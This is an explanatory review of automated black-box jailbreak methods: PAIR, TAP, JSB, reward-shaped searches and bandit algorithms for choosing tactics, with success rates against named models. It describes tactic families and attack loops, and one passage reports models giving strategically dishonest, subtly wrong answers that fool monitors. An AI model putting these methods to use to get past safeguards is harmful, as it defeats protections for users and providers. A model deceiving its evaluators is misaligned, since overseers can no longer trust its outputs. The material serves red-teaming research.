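# How attackers choose and order jailbreak tactics against black-box language models

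## What an attacker without inside access can see, choose and count

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse, such as working instructions for a cyberattack. Most developers also run filters around their models, but attackers and researchers have still found dozens of tactics, meaning reusable ways of disguising or framing a harmful request, and they keep finding more. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) remark in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* that discovering one more jailbreak no longer counts as much of a research contribution. The harder problem now is deciding, with a limited number of tries, which tactic to use first and what to do when the model refuses. Researchers have applied standard tools for making decisions under uncertainty, including bandit algorithms, Markov chains and reinforcement learning.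 Much of this work falls under red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

### The threat model

What attackers can do depends on how much of the model they can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study that broke twelve published defences, distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. At the next level down, the attacker lacks the weights but gets the model's numerical scores for each possible next token. At the lowest level, the attacker can only send text and read the text that comes back. "Black-box access" here means this lowest level, which is roughly what an ordinary customer of a hosted chatbot has.

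Four parties take part in an automated black-box attack. Someone supplies a harmful request. An attacker model, itself a language model, rewrites the request using some tactic. The target model replies to the rewritten version. A judge (another model, a set of rules or a person) decides whether the reply fulfils the request. "Target model" here includes the provider's filters, because the attacker interacts with the model and its filters as a single system. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of flagship models by the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note that companies hosting their own models can add layers of defence beyond safety training, and usually do.

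The attacker model need not be especially capable. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) compared three attacker models against the same target. GPT-3.5, the one from a major commercial lab, succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 78% and 88% for two open models. They suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training got in the way, and that open models are easier to hold to a fixed output format.

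Shukla and colleagues show their judge the original request and the reply, but not the disguised version of the request. A disguise good enough to hide the harmful purpose from the target model might also hide it from a judge that saw only the disguised text. Even with this precaution, judges disagree with one another enough to affect comparisons between papers.

Finally, the attacker can send only a limited number of messages. Each one costs money, takes time and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Shukla and colleagues point out that finding the best tactic by trying every one on every request would take some 100,000 messages for about 100 tactics and 1,000 requests, with a growing risk of detection.

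### Tactic and wording

Timm and colleagues distinguish between which tactic an attacker uses and how the attacker words it. They define a "primitive" as a single technique and a "variant" as a fully specified message (or short script of messages) built from one or more primitives. Their 67 primitives yield more than 100 million valid variants, even though they allow at most one encoding or similar transformation per variant.

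So an attacker can hope to learn something about each of 67 tactics, but cannot test every wording. Tactics also last longer than exact wordings, because providers patch specific texts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues therefore expected verbatim copies to do poorly and wrote new versions that used the same mechanisms. When a model refuses, the attacker cannot tell whether the tactic failed or only that wording of it.

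An attacker can also vary the request itself, which most selection methods hold fixed. Shukla and colleagues found that, with no jailbreak applied, requests phrased in technical language succeeded 11% more often on average than simple ones.

Jailbreak tactics fall into six main families. Hypothetical or historical framing moves the request into an imagined or past setting. Role-play has the model answer as a character or a member of a profession. Obfuscation and encoding change the text's spelling, script, cipher or language so that it no longer resembles the examples used in safety training. Persuasion uses techniques that influence people, such as appeals to authority or urgency. Literary disguise turns the request into verse, fable or story. Splitting breaks the request into innocuous pieces that the model has to reassemble.

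Published taxonomies divide jailbreak tactics differently. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into seven families by mechanism and puts appeals to authority under persuasion, separate from role-play and fiction. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of the filters that supervise language models, lists thirteen techniques under three headings and groups authority, role-play and hypothetical framing together. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classes both nested fiction and the splitting of requests as template attacks. Attackers also combine tactics. Most of the 1,364 attack conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues labelled by hand needed more than one label.

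The disagreement matters in practice because a selection method keeps its statistics per tactic. A longer list is less likely to group together approaches that behave differently, but the method takes longer to gather evidence on each entry.

The choice of tactic matters a lot against many targets, and the best choice differs from one target to the next. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 attacks on nine models with the same 160 forbidden questions. Against Google's PaLM 2, one human-written role-play template worked on 88% of the questions, while translation into Zulu worked on 1%. Against Meta's Llama 3, the template never worked and the translation worked on 14%. Both tactics did worse against Llama 3 than asking the questions undisguised, which worked on 39%, presumably because some of the questions were mild.

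More recent evidence also suggests that skill in choosing primitives helps a lot when some combination of them works on the target model. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of their primitives and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had put together by judgement. They counted a combination as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five harm domains, such as biology or cyberattacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the expert's (77%) were universal. Against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 (2%) and 231 (46%). Neither set contained a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because no combination of these primitives works well enough on those two models.

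### The loop, and two early versions of it

Timm and colleagues ran a static test, in which they fixed every message in advance. Most of the methods covered here are dynamic, meaning that they adapt to the target's replies. Nasr and colleagues find that most adaptive attacks share the same four-step loop. The attacker proposes one or more candidate messages, scores the replies, selects the candidates worth keeping, and updates whatever generates the next proposals.

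Suppose an attacker with tactics A, B and C tries a request under A and then under B, and the judge scores the replies 0 and 0.3. The attacker keeps the B version and updates its choices so that B is more likely next time. The same loop can describe a genetic algorithm, reinforcement learning on the attacker model's weights, or a person at a keyboard. These methods differ mostly in the update step, and in particular in whether it changes anything at the level of tactics.

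In the best-known early methods it does not. Chao and colleagues' method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), works like this:

1. The attacker model, which has the harmful goal in its instructions, writes a candidate prompt along with a short assessment of what might improve on earlier ones.
2. The target answers the prompt with no memory of previous attempts.
3. The judge marks the reply as a success or a failure.
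4. After a failure, the prompt, the reply and the verdict go into the attacker model's conversation history, and it writes another prompt.

PAIR runs 30 of these conversations side by side for three rounds each, so it sends at most 90 messages per request. The attacker model's instructions come in three versions, built around role-play, logical argument and appeal to authority. PAIR assigns different versions to different conversations, regardless of the results. When Chao and colleagues tested the versions separately against Vicuna, an open model, role-play alone accounted for 82 of 88 successes. A method that kept track of tactics could have shifted its messages to role-play. They also found that most successes came in the first or second round, with little gain from further rounds. Starting a new conversation therefore seemed to work better than refining an existing one, although a new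 conversation in PAIR still uses one of the same three approaches.

Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards those that have drifted off the topic of the request, which saves messages to the target. TAP sends the rest, scores the replies from 1 to 10, and keeps the ten best prompts for the next round, for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation and no discarding.

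Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 messages, compared with 44% and 47.1 messages for PAIR. TAP adds branching and an off-topic filter to PAIR. Removing the branching lowered TAP's success rate to 48%. Removing the filter lowered it to 72% and raised the average to 55.4 messages.

TAP selects individual prompts. If every role-play prompt in the tree scores badly, TAP drops those prompts but keeps no record that role-play failed, and it carries nothing over to the next request.

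Later papers use PAIR and TAP mainly as baselines. *MAJIC* (Qi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that chooses among five tactics with a Markov chain, and reports success rates against GPT-4o of 32.7% for PAIR and 35.5% for TAP. Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 94% for TAP on the same model, with different requests and a different judge, so the baseline figures need some caution.

### What to count

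Four quantities appear in nearly every paper. To define them, suppose an attacker has five harmful requests and may send at most ten messages for each, stopping at the first success.

| Request | Messages sent | Success | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4 | yes | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | no | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | yes | 0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | no | 0 |

The query budget is the cap, here ten messages per request.

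The attack success rate is the share of requests with at least one success within the budget, here three out of five, or 60%. Write $r_{i,b}=1$ if the judge accepts the reply to the $b$-th message for request $i$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ requests and budget $B$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{b\le B} r_{i,b}.$$

Shukla and colleagues allow one attempt per request, so $B=1$ and the maximum disappears. As $B$ grows, the rate can rise but never fall. In the example, a budget of three would have given 40%. A success rate reported without its budget is fairly uninformative, because the budget can change the rate a lot. Qi and colleagues report 12.25% for their method against GPT-4o with one message per request and 95.75% with forty.

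The average query count is the mean number of messages per request, and it depends on how failures are counted. The mean is 27/5 = 5.4 if each failed request counts as the full ten messages, and 7/3, or about 2.3, if only successes are included. Chao and colleagues average over successes, so they have no figure for PAIR against Claude 2, where it never succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues include failures, and list PAIR at 60 messages against Llama 2 with a success rate of zero.

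The size of the cap also affects the average. Qi and colleagues list one baseline that never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80.0 messages, which suggests that they counted each failed request as 80. Their own method's headline success rate on GPT-4o matches that of its forty-message runs. If that reading is right, a failure adds twice as many messages to a baseline's total as to their method's, and some of the reported gap in efficiency comes from this difference in counting.

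The harmfulness score grades how useful a reply would be to someone with bad intentions, usually from 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues score a reply on whether it avoids refusing and on how specific and convincing it is. The mean in the table is 0.36 over all five requests and 0.6 over the three successes. This measure helps identify replies that technically comply but help nobody. Qi and colleagues' method has a 95.7% success rate against GPT-4o but a harmfulness score of only 0.55, so many of its successes must have been vague or partial.

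Suppose the four messages for request 2 used tactics A, A, B and C, and C worked. An attacker who started with C might have needed only one message, and requests 3 and 5 might have succeeded with a better order. To choose a better order, the attacker has to decide which tactic to try before the target has replied to anything, what to learn from a failed attempt, and what to try next.

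## What refusals and partial answers tell the attacker

PAIR and TAP use only the judge's verdict or score to decide when to stop and which attempts to keep. A failed attempt usually contains more information than that. For example, the target may have answered a harmless version of the question or declined to discuss the topic, and an attacker who can tell the two apart may choose the next tactic better.

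### Kinds of reply

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, points out that replies to harmful requests do not divide cleanly into refusals and compliance. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into seven "stances". The last column below gives the most natural reading of each stance.

| Stance | What the reply does | What it suggests about the attempt |
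|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Declines and supplies nothing | The disguise did not hide the purpose |
| Refuse and redirect | Declines and offers a safe alternative | The target understood the topic and rejected the request |
| Deflect | Answers a harmless question or a harmless reading of the request | The disguise avoided a refusal but lost the request |
| Comply | Attempts the request, however badly | The tactic got through |
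| Mixed | Both declines and supplies content | The tactic got partly through |
| Restate | Only repeats or paraphrases the request | Very little |
| Undetermined | Too garbled or incomplete to classify | Very little |

Some of these inferences are unreliable, because a refusal may be caused by one unlucky wording or may come from a filter instead of the model.

The stances also leave out quality. "Comply" covers any attempt at the request, and many attempts are poor. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. They also found that tactics that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse, so a tactic can avoid nearly every refusal and still produce answers of very little use to the attacker.

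*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, defines partial compliance as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, and that never mentions holding anything back. An attacker cannot detect this from the tone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* addresses the problem by scoring separately whether a reply legitimises the harmful aim and whether it enables that aim. A reply can condemn the aim and still contain usable instructions, which are almost all the attacker cares about.

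### Learning from failures alone

Suppose tactics A, B and C each fail ten times. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns that all three work poorly, but not which works best. Many learning algorithms learn nothing from these failures, because they change their preference for an option in proportion to $r-\bar r$, where $r$ is the latest result and $\bar r$ is the average of comparable results. If every result is 0, the average is also 0 and the preferences don't change.

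*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning on language models, calls this the sparse-reward wall. In one of its training runs, a model learning to fix software bugs passed at least one test in only about 5% of attempts. Its average reward was slightly lower at step 146 than at step 16.

A verdict also carries little information when the outcome is nearly certain. If a tactic works with probability $p$, one yes-or-no result carries

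$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ but only 0.14 bits at $p=0.02$.

Knowing only whether each attempt succeeded or failed doesn't help an attacker choose what to try next within a single request. An attacker who stops at the first success chooses another tactic only when every earlier one has failed, so they could have set the whole order in advance. The results can only improve the order for future requests.

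A graded score can help an attacker rank tactics that have all failed so far. If the replies to tactic A average 0, those to B 0.05 and those to C 0.3, then C looks the most promising. This ranking is useful only if some failures are partial and a partial success with a tactic makes a full success more likely, and neither is guaranteed.

The experimental evidence is mixed. Mehrotra and colleagues reran TAP against GPT-4 Turbo with a yes-or-no judge score in place of the 1-to-10 scale. TAP succeeded on 86% of requests, compared with 84% on the finer scale, and used about the same number of messages. The coarser score probably removed little useful information, because successes were common against that target and the attacker model could still use GPT-4 Turbo's replies.

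Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, compared graded and binary rewards more directly. They trained a small reinforcement learning agent to choose among five ways of rewriting a prompt template, such as shortening or rephrasing it. The graded reward was the similarity of the target's reply to a reference answer, from 0 to 1. The binary reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table gives the success rates in percent.

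| Target model | Plain request | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3 | 63.1 | 46.4 |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8 | 59.2 | 49.4 |

The binary reward was clearly better on Qwen3 and Tiny Aya. The graded reward did slightly better on the two Llama models, but the confidence intervals overlapped. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues put guard models around the targets, which made success rarer, the graded reward did better in every combination.

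A binary reward seems to work when successes are frequent enough to learn from. Outside jailbreaking, *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly found that a binary reward was enough for mazes, which the model could often solve from the start, but gave almost no signal on harder puzzles where the success rate began near zero. Plain requests did no better against Qwen3 than against the larger Llama model, so the relevant success rate is presumably the one with the tactics applied.

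The comparison favours the binary reward in one respect, because the test for success is almost the same as the binary reward's own test. Mohammedalamen and colleagues counted a reply as a success if its similarity to a reference answer reached 0.7 and it contained no refusal words. This similarity is also a rough proxy for harm, and they acknowledge that some of the reference answers may be refusals.

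### JSB step by step

Tan and colleagues built their seven stances into an attack called Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB). Its judge, Jev, is a model that returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing out a verdict. In one call, Jev estimates the probability of each stance and rates the reply's relevance, specificity and completeness from 0 to 1. JSB then computes a score $m$ from the probability that the target engaged with the request and the specificity $S$:

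$$P_{\text{engage}}=P(\text{comply})+P(\text{mixed}),\qquad m=P_{\text{engage}}\times S.$$

If Jev gives a reply a 0.5 probability of "comply", a 0.2 probability of "mixed" and a specificity of 0.4, the score is $(0.5+0.2)\times 0.4=0.28$.

The formula multiplies engagement by specificity, so a clear refusal and a compliant but empty answer both score about 0. JSB stops searching when a score reaches 0.7. On Jev's scale, a reply with some concrete details but major gaps has a specificity of two-thirds, so it scores at most 0.67 and cannot end the search, even if engagement is certain.

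JSB runs six conversations, or threads, in parallel. Each starts with one of four tactics: role-play, obfuscation, an appeal to authority, or splitting the request. After each reply, JSB applies one of three rules to the thread:

1. **Refine.** If the score beats the thread's previous best and the target engaged, the thread keeps its approach and asks for more specificity or more completeness, whichever is weaker. "Engaged" means that $P_{\text{engage}}$ is above 0.5 and that the most likely stance is "comply" or "mixed".
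2. **Switch.** If the score did not improve or the target did not engage, the thread moves to an option it has not tried, but keeps its conversation history.
3. **Restart.** If the thread has tried every option and is still stuck, it continues from the highest-scoring conversation in any thread, with a new tactic.

Suppose an attacker starts a thread with tactic A and gets a flat refusal, which scores 0. The attacker switches to B and gets a reply that scores 0.28. Because the score rose and the target engaged, the attacker keeps B and asks for more detail. If the next reply scores 0.24, the attacker moves on to another tactic, perhaps C, even though a drop of 0.04 could easily be noise.

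The switching rule's list of untried options includes the two requests for a more specific or more complete answer, so a thread can ask the target for more detail on an approach that the target has just refused.

JSB follows fixed rules, despite the word "bandit" in its name. A bandit algorithm would record how well each tactic had done and shift towards the better ones, but JSB keeps no such record and starts every request afresh.

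The rules also don't distinguish between all seven stances. A flat refusal and a harmless reinterpretation both count as "not engaged", so both lead to a switch. The difference between them affects only a one-sentence diagnosis, which the attacker model receives along with the last reply, a score from 1 to 10 and the next instruction.

### How much the feedback contributes

Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which reuses a library of tactics. All four used the same attacker model and had ten messages per request. The table gives success rates in percent on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

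| Target | JSB | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, average | 84.4 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78 | 67 | 39 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 | 62 | 22 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

On a second set of requests, JSB averaged 95.2% on the open models and TAP averaged 87.0%. JSB's leads on the open models are fairly large, but these models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and are far from the current frontier. The closed models are also lightweight versions. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB led by four requests out of 100 with a single random seed, which could well be chance. With a larger budget of 40 messages, JSB reached 31% on Haiku and TAP reached 25%.

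It is unclear how much of JSB's lead comes from the feedback. Tan and colleagues varied the message budget, the stopping threshold and the attacker model, but they did not run JSB without its diagnosis or with a yes-or-no score.

The message budgets give some reason to doubt that feedback explains JSB's lead. If the six threads take turns, the first six messages go out before any thread has a reply to learn from, so only the last four messages in a budget of ten can use feedback, and none can in a budget of five. Yet with five messages JSB already led the best baseline by 12 to 14 points on three of the open models. In that case something else must explain the early lead, perhaps the explicit instructions for the opening tactics.

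Jev could also raise JSB's success rate without improving the search. When no reply reaches the stopping threshold, each method submits the attempt that its own judge scored highest, and only that attempt counts towards the success rate. PAIR and TAP used GPT-4o mini as their judge, so if Jev is better at picking the most harmful reply, JSB would have a higher success rate even with the same replies.

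One result suggests that JSB's guidance helps the attacker model. When the older Vicuna-13B replaced Mixtral as the attacker, JSB lost 8 points against one target, while TAP lost 44 and PAIR lost 20. But the guidance includes both the diagnosis and fixed instructions for each tactic, and either could be responsible.

In longer runs on the open models, raising the stopping threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased the success rate from 87.8% to 90.6% and the average number of messages from 8.9 to 13.0. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 messages without improving the success rate further.

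### When the score rewards the wrong thing

A wrong score can reduce an attack's success far more than a coarse one. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced TAP's GPT-4 judge with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker judge often scored failed attempts as successes, so TAP stopped early, after an average of 4.4 messages. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases also lowered the rate to 4%. That version also lacked TAP's off-topic filter, but removing the filter alone had lowered the rate by only 12 percentage points.

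For an attacker choosing among tactics, the judge's most important job is to rank them correctly. Souly and colleagues compared the rankings that automated judges and human raters gave to 17 tactics. When they counted every reply without refusal phrases as a success, the resulting ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human one. An attacker who relied on it would have tended to favour the worse tactics. The correlation was 0.25 for PAIR's judge and 0.85 for their own, StrongREJECT, which uses the formula

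$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

JSB's score has much the same form. Tan and colleagues also report results on a version of StrongREJECT, where JSB averages 0.833 and TAP averages 0.725 on the open models with AdvBench. That evaluator is a separate model from Jev but scores similar qualities, so it is not a fully independent check.

Optimising against a judge may not make the replies more harmful. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people rate replies from different stages of several automated attacks, and found no clear rise in harmfulness as the attacks went on. But the raters saw only replies that an automated judge had already flagged, so the attacks may still have improved by producing flagged replies more often.

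Some replies are hard for any judge to assess. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are subtly wrong. These answers fooled every output-based monitor they tested, and more capable models were better at writing them. Grading for specificity does not help, because a detailed wrong answer can score as well as a correct one. The attacker may then stop searching after getting a useless answer. *Training with Honeypots* shows that developers can also train models to fail in a similar way.

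### Rewards built by hand

JSB's score is a product of two numbers. Other methods use reward shaping, which adds rewards for signs of progress. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), which learns preferences over a tree of tactics, uses a particularly elaborate version. Its judge scores replies from 0 to 10, and 7 or more counts as success. The first four points are worth 2 units of reward each, the next three are worth 6 each, and the last three are worth 10 each. TRAP then adds bonuses for near misses, quick successes, improvement over the best score so far, variety and staying on topic. It subtracts penalties for refusals, irrelevant replies and lack of progress.

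These terms build in assumptions about what makes a tactic good. For example, the improvement bonus makes a tactic's reward depend on what the attacker tried before it. Suppose the attacker tries tactic A first on a request and scores 5, then tries tactic B and scores 5 again. The replies were equally good, but only A improved on the previous best score. Leaving aside the terms that are equal for both, A's reward is therefore 43.4 units and B's is 15.4. Similarly, a success on the first message gets a 24-unit bonus that the same success on the fourth message would not. TRAP rescales the rewards before learning from them, which reduces these gaps but does not remove their cause.

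The near-miss bonus grows as the score approaches 7 and disappears at 7, so a failed attempt can get a larger reward than a successful one. If the previous best score was 5 and the attacker has already sent at least three messages, a reply scoring 6.9 gets 43.0 units and one scoring 7 gets 40.9, again leaving aside terms that are the same for both. This can happen only if the judge gives fractional scores, because a 7 always gets a larger reward than a 6.

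TRAP also detects refusals with a word list. Souly and colleagues' comparison showed that the absence of refusal phrases is a bad guide to whether a tactic worked. But the refusal penalty is only 2 units, so mistakes in detecting refusals probably matter less than mistakes in the main score.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh fixed all these coefficients by design and used the same values for every target. They ablated the tree and the retrieval of past examples but not the reward, so we can't tell whether a simpler reward would have worked as well. They also used the same judge for the reward and for the main success rates. The detailed reward did not help against GPT-OSS-120B, where every configuration scored 0%.

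Other evidence gives little reason to expect that extra reward terms will help much. Mohammedalamen and colleagues added a bonus of 10 or 20 for passing a similarity threshold, on top of their graded reward, and saw no measurable gain on any target. In the neighbouring field of automated cyber defence, Bates and Hicks (2025) found in *Less is more?* that sparse rewards made training more stable and produced more effective agents than a typical hand-built dense reward.

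Combining signals can also fail because the attacker model learns mostly from one of them. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attacker model whose reward averaged the output of a moderation classifier and a set of rule-based checks. The model mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. There was only one training run per configuration, so this is weak evidence of how often that happens.

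One way to limit the damage is to not let the judge decide whether an attack succeeded. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), one AI agent attacks another that can use tools. Successes are rare at first, so a judge rewards the attacking agent for a coherent strategy. But the reward for success depends on whether the target ran the intended tool commands or leaked a particular piece of text, which a program can verify. A bad judge could still misdirect the search, but it could not record a failure as a success. This works when the harm is an action that leaves a trace. An attacker who wants harmful instructions usually has no equivalent check short of trying them out.

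## Finding the best single tactic by trial and error

An attacker with many harmful requests can use the early ones to find out which tactics work on the target and then favour those tactics on the rest. Bandit algorithms are a standard way to do this.

### The bandit problem

The name "bandit" comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown payout rates. The gambler can learn a machine's rate only by playing it, and each play on a bad machine uses up a chance to play a good one. For the attacker, each tactic is a machine and each message is a play. Sending a request under tactic A shows whether A worked on that request, but not whether B or C would have.

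The simplest method is to try every tactic equally often and then commit to the best. This uses as many messages on hopeless tactics as on promising ones, and it can take many messages to separate tactics with similar success rates. If one tactic works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, the attacker needs about 200 tries of each before the expected gap between their measured success rates is twice its standard error. Bandit algorithms save messages by dropping bad tactics early and trying those close to the best more often.

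Researchers measure these algorithms by their regret. Let $r_{t,i}=1$ if tactic $i$ would work on request $t$, and 0 otherwise, and let $a_t$ be the tactic that the attacker actually uses. After $T$ requests, the regret is

$$R_T=\max_i\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,i}-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,a_t}.$$

Suppose tactics A, B and C would work on 10, 60 and 50 of 100 requests. An attacker who succeeds on 48 has a regret of 12 (60 − 48), or 0.12 per request. An algorithm has "sublinear" regret if the regret per request shrinks towards zero as the number of requests $T$ grows.

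Regret compares the algorithm with the best single tactic, not with the best tactic for each request. If A works only on requests where B fails, an attacker who always knew which of the two to use would succeed on 70 requests. An algorithm can have zero regret and still succeed on ten fewer.

### Thompson sampling and EXP3

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each tactic's success rate. For yes-or-no results, this is usually a Beta distribution with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The algorithm works like this:

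1. Start every tactic at Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.
2. For each request, draw one random success rate from each tactic's distribution.
3. Use the tactic with the highest draw.
4. If it works, add 1 to that tactic's $\alpha$. If it fails, add 1 to its $\beta$.

Suppose the target has refused tactic A five times, B has worked on two of five requests, and the attacker has not tried C.

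| Tactic | Results so far | Distribution | Mean | Chance of going next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 5 | Beta(1, 6) | 1/7 | 3% |
| B | 2 of 5 | Beta(3, 4) | 3/7 | 41% |
| C | Untried | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | 56% |

A's mean is 1/7 instead of 0 because five refusals do not rule out that A sometimes works. C is most likely to go next because the attacker knows nothing about it and its draws are often high. If C fails, its mean falls to 1/3 and its chance of going next falls to 34%, while B's rises to 61%. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes this as balancing immediate performance against information that may improve future performance.

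Thompson sampling assumes that each tactic has a fixed success rate. EXP3, another standard algorithm, does not. Its guarantee holds even if the requests arrive in the worst possible order. With $n$ tactics and a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, EXP3 works like this:

1. Give every tactic a weight $w_i=1$.
2. For each request, choose tactic $i$ with probability $p_i=(1-\lambda)\,w_i/\sum_j w_j+\lambda/n$. The second term makes sure that every tactic keeps getting some tries.
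3. If the tactic works, multiply its weight by $\exp(\lambda/(n p_i))$. If it fails, leave the weights alone.

With three tactics and $\lambda=0.3$, a first success for B multiplies its weight by $e^{0.3}\approx1.35$ and raises its probability of being chosen from 33% to 38%. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for an unlikely tactic having fewer chances to succeed.

If the target refused tactic A five times, EXP3 would still choose tactics with its starting probabilities, while Thompson sampling would have almost stopped choosing A. EXP3 could therefore be slow to learn about a target that refuses nearly everything.

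### A test with 70 tactics

Shukla and colleagues ran the largest test of these algorithms on jailbreaks, using 70 tactics and 15 open-weight models with 270 million to 120 billion parameters. They used 9,036 requests for exploration and 1,239 for testing, drawn from six domains, including finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. They recorded every model's reply to every combination of tactic and request, so they could run the algorithms on the saved results.

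The attack has two versions. In the first, the algorithm tries one tactic on each exploration request and updates its preferences. The attacker then freezes the preferences and draws a tactic from them for each test request. In the second, the algorithm keeps learning during the test. The extra learning made little difference, adding 5 or 6 percentage points for two of the algorithms. The test requests add only 14% to the data the algorithm already has, so a large gain would have been surprising.

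With frozen preferences and one try per test request, Thompson sampling beat random choice by about 37% and EXP3 beat it by about 27%. These gains seem to be in percentage points. The table gives average success rates for a variant that drew exploration requests from five domains and test requests from the sixth.

| Algorithm | Uses the text of the request | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised weighted majority | No | 86.2 |
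| Thompson sampling | No | 84.6 |
| EXP3 | No | 73.0 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 69.7 |
| SquareCB | Yes | 54.1 |
| LinearCB | Yes | 47.2 |

The averages were within about 6 points of the main experiment's, so attackers apparently do not need to practise on the kind of request they care about. If the gains over random choice were similar here, random choice would have succeeded on roughly 47% of requests.

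Randomised weighted majority is more a reference point than a practical attack, because it tries all 70 tactics on each exploration request, which takes 70 messages instead of one. Thompson sampling came within 2 points of it with a seventieth of the messages.

EXP3 probably did worse than Thompson sampling partly because its $\lambda/n$ term keeps making some choices random even after the attacker freezes the preferences. The standard formula gives $\lambda\approx0.14$ for 70 tactics and 9,036 requests, so about one test request in seven would get a random tactic. (The formula that Shukla and colleagues print omits the number of requests and would give $\lambda=1$, which makes every choice random. Their results rule that out, so the omission is presumably a typo.) An attacker who had finished learning could avoid these random choices by always using the tactic with the largest weight.

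Thompson sampling, EXP3 and the three algorithms that use the text of the request all did much worse without the exploration phase, when they had to learn on the 1,239 test requests alone. That gave them only about 18 tries per tactic, compared with 129 in the full exploration set. Randomised weighted majority did about as well as before. An attacker with a few dozen requests would therefore get little from a bandit over 70 tactics unless they had practised beforehand. Practising on the target means sending thousands of messages that the provider can see, which is one reason to learn on a proxy model instead.

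The theoretical guarantees don't help much at this scale either. EXP3's regret per request is at most a constant times $\sqrt{n\ln n/T}$, which is 0.18 here before multiplying by the constant, so an algorithm could satisfy this bound while doing 18 points worse than the best tactic. The guarantee also covers only the learning phase, not the frozen one. The measured regret is more informative, and Thompson sampling's was close to zero on Llama 3.1 8B.

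Shukla and colleagues also let the attacker try several different tactics on each test request and counted a success if any worked. Two tries raised the success rate by up to 19 points and five tries by up to 36. With five tries, the best average success rate over the 15 models was 97%. Bandits still beat random choice, but by a smaller margin than with one try, since five random tactics will often include a good one.

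Extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. The judge agreed with the reference labels on about 95% of a validation set. If a judge wrongly accepted 3% of failed replies, and its errors were independent, five failed replies would produce at least one false success about 14% of the time.

### Where the gain comes from

A success rate of 85% is less dramatic given that the 15 models already fulfilled 44% of the test requests on average with no tactic applied. Some of the requests may be fairly mild. When Shukla and colleagues asked annotators to rate 120 requests from the same collection effort, 15% of the ratings were "not harmful", although most of those ratings came from annotators who lacked the expertise to have written the request.

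Random choice, at roughly 47%, is barely better than using no tactic, and many tactics are worse than using none. The strongest of the 70 averaged 73% across the models, and the weakest, an encoding, averaged 5%. A bandit helps in large part by steering the attacker away from the tactics that reduce success.

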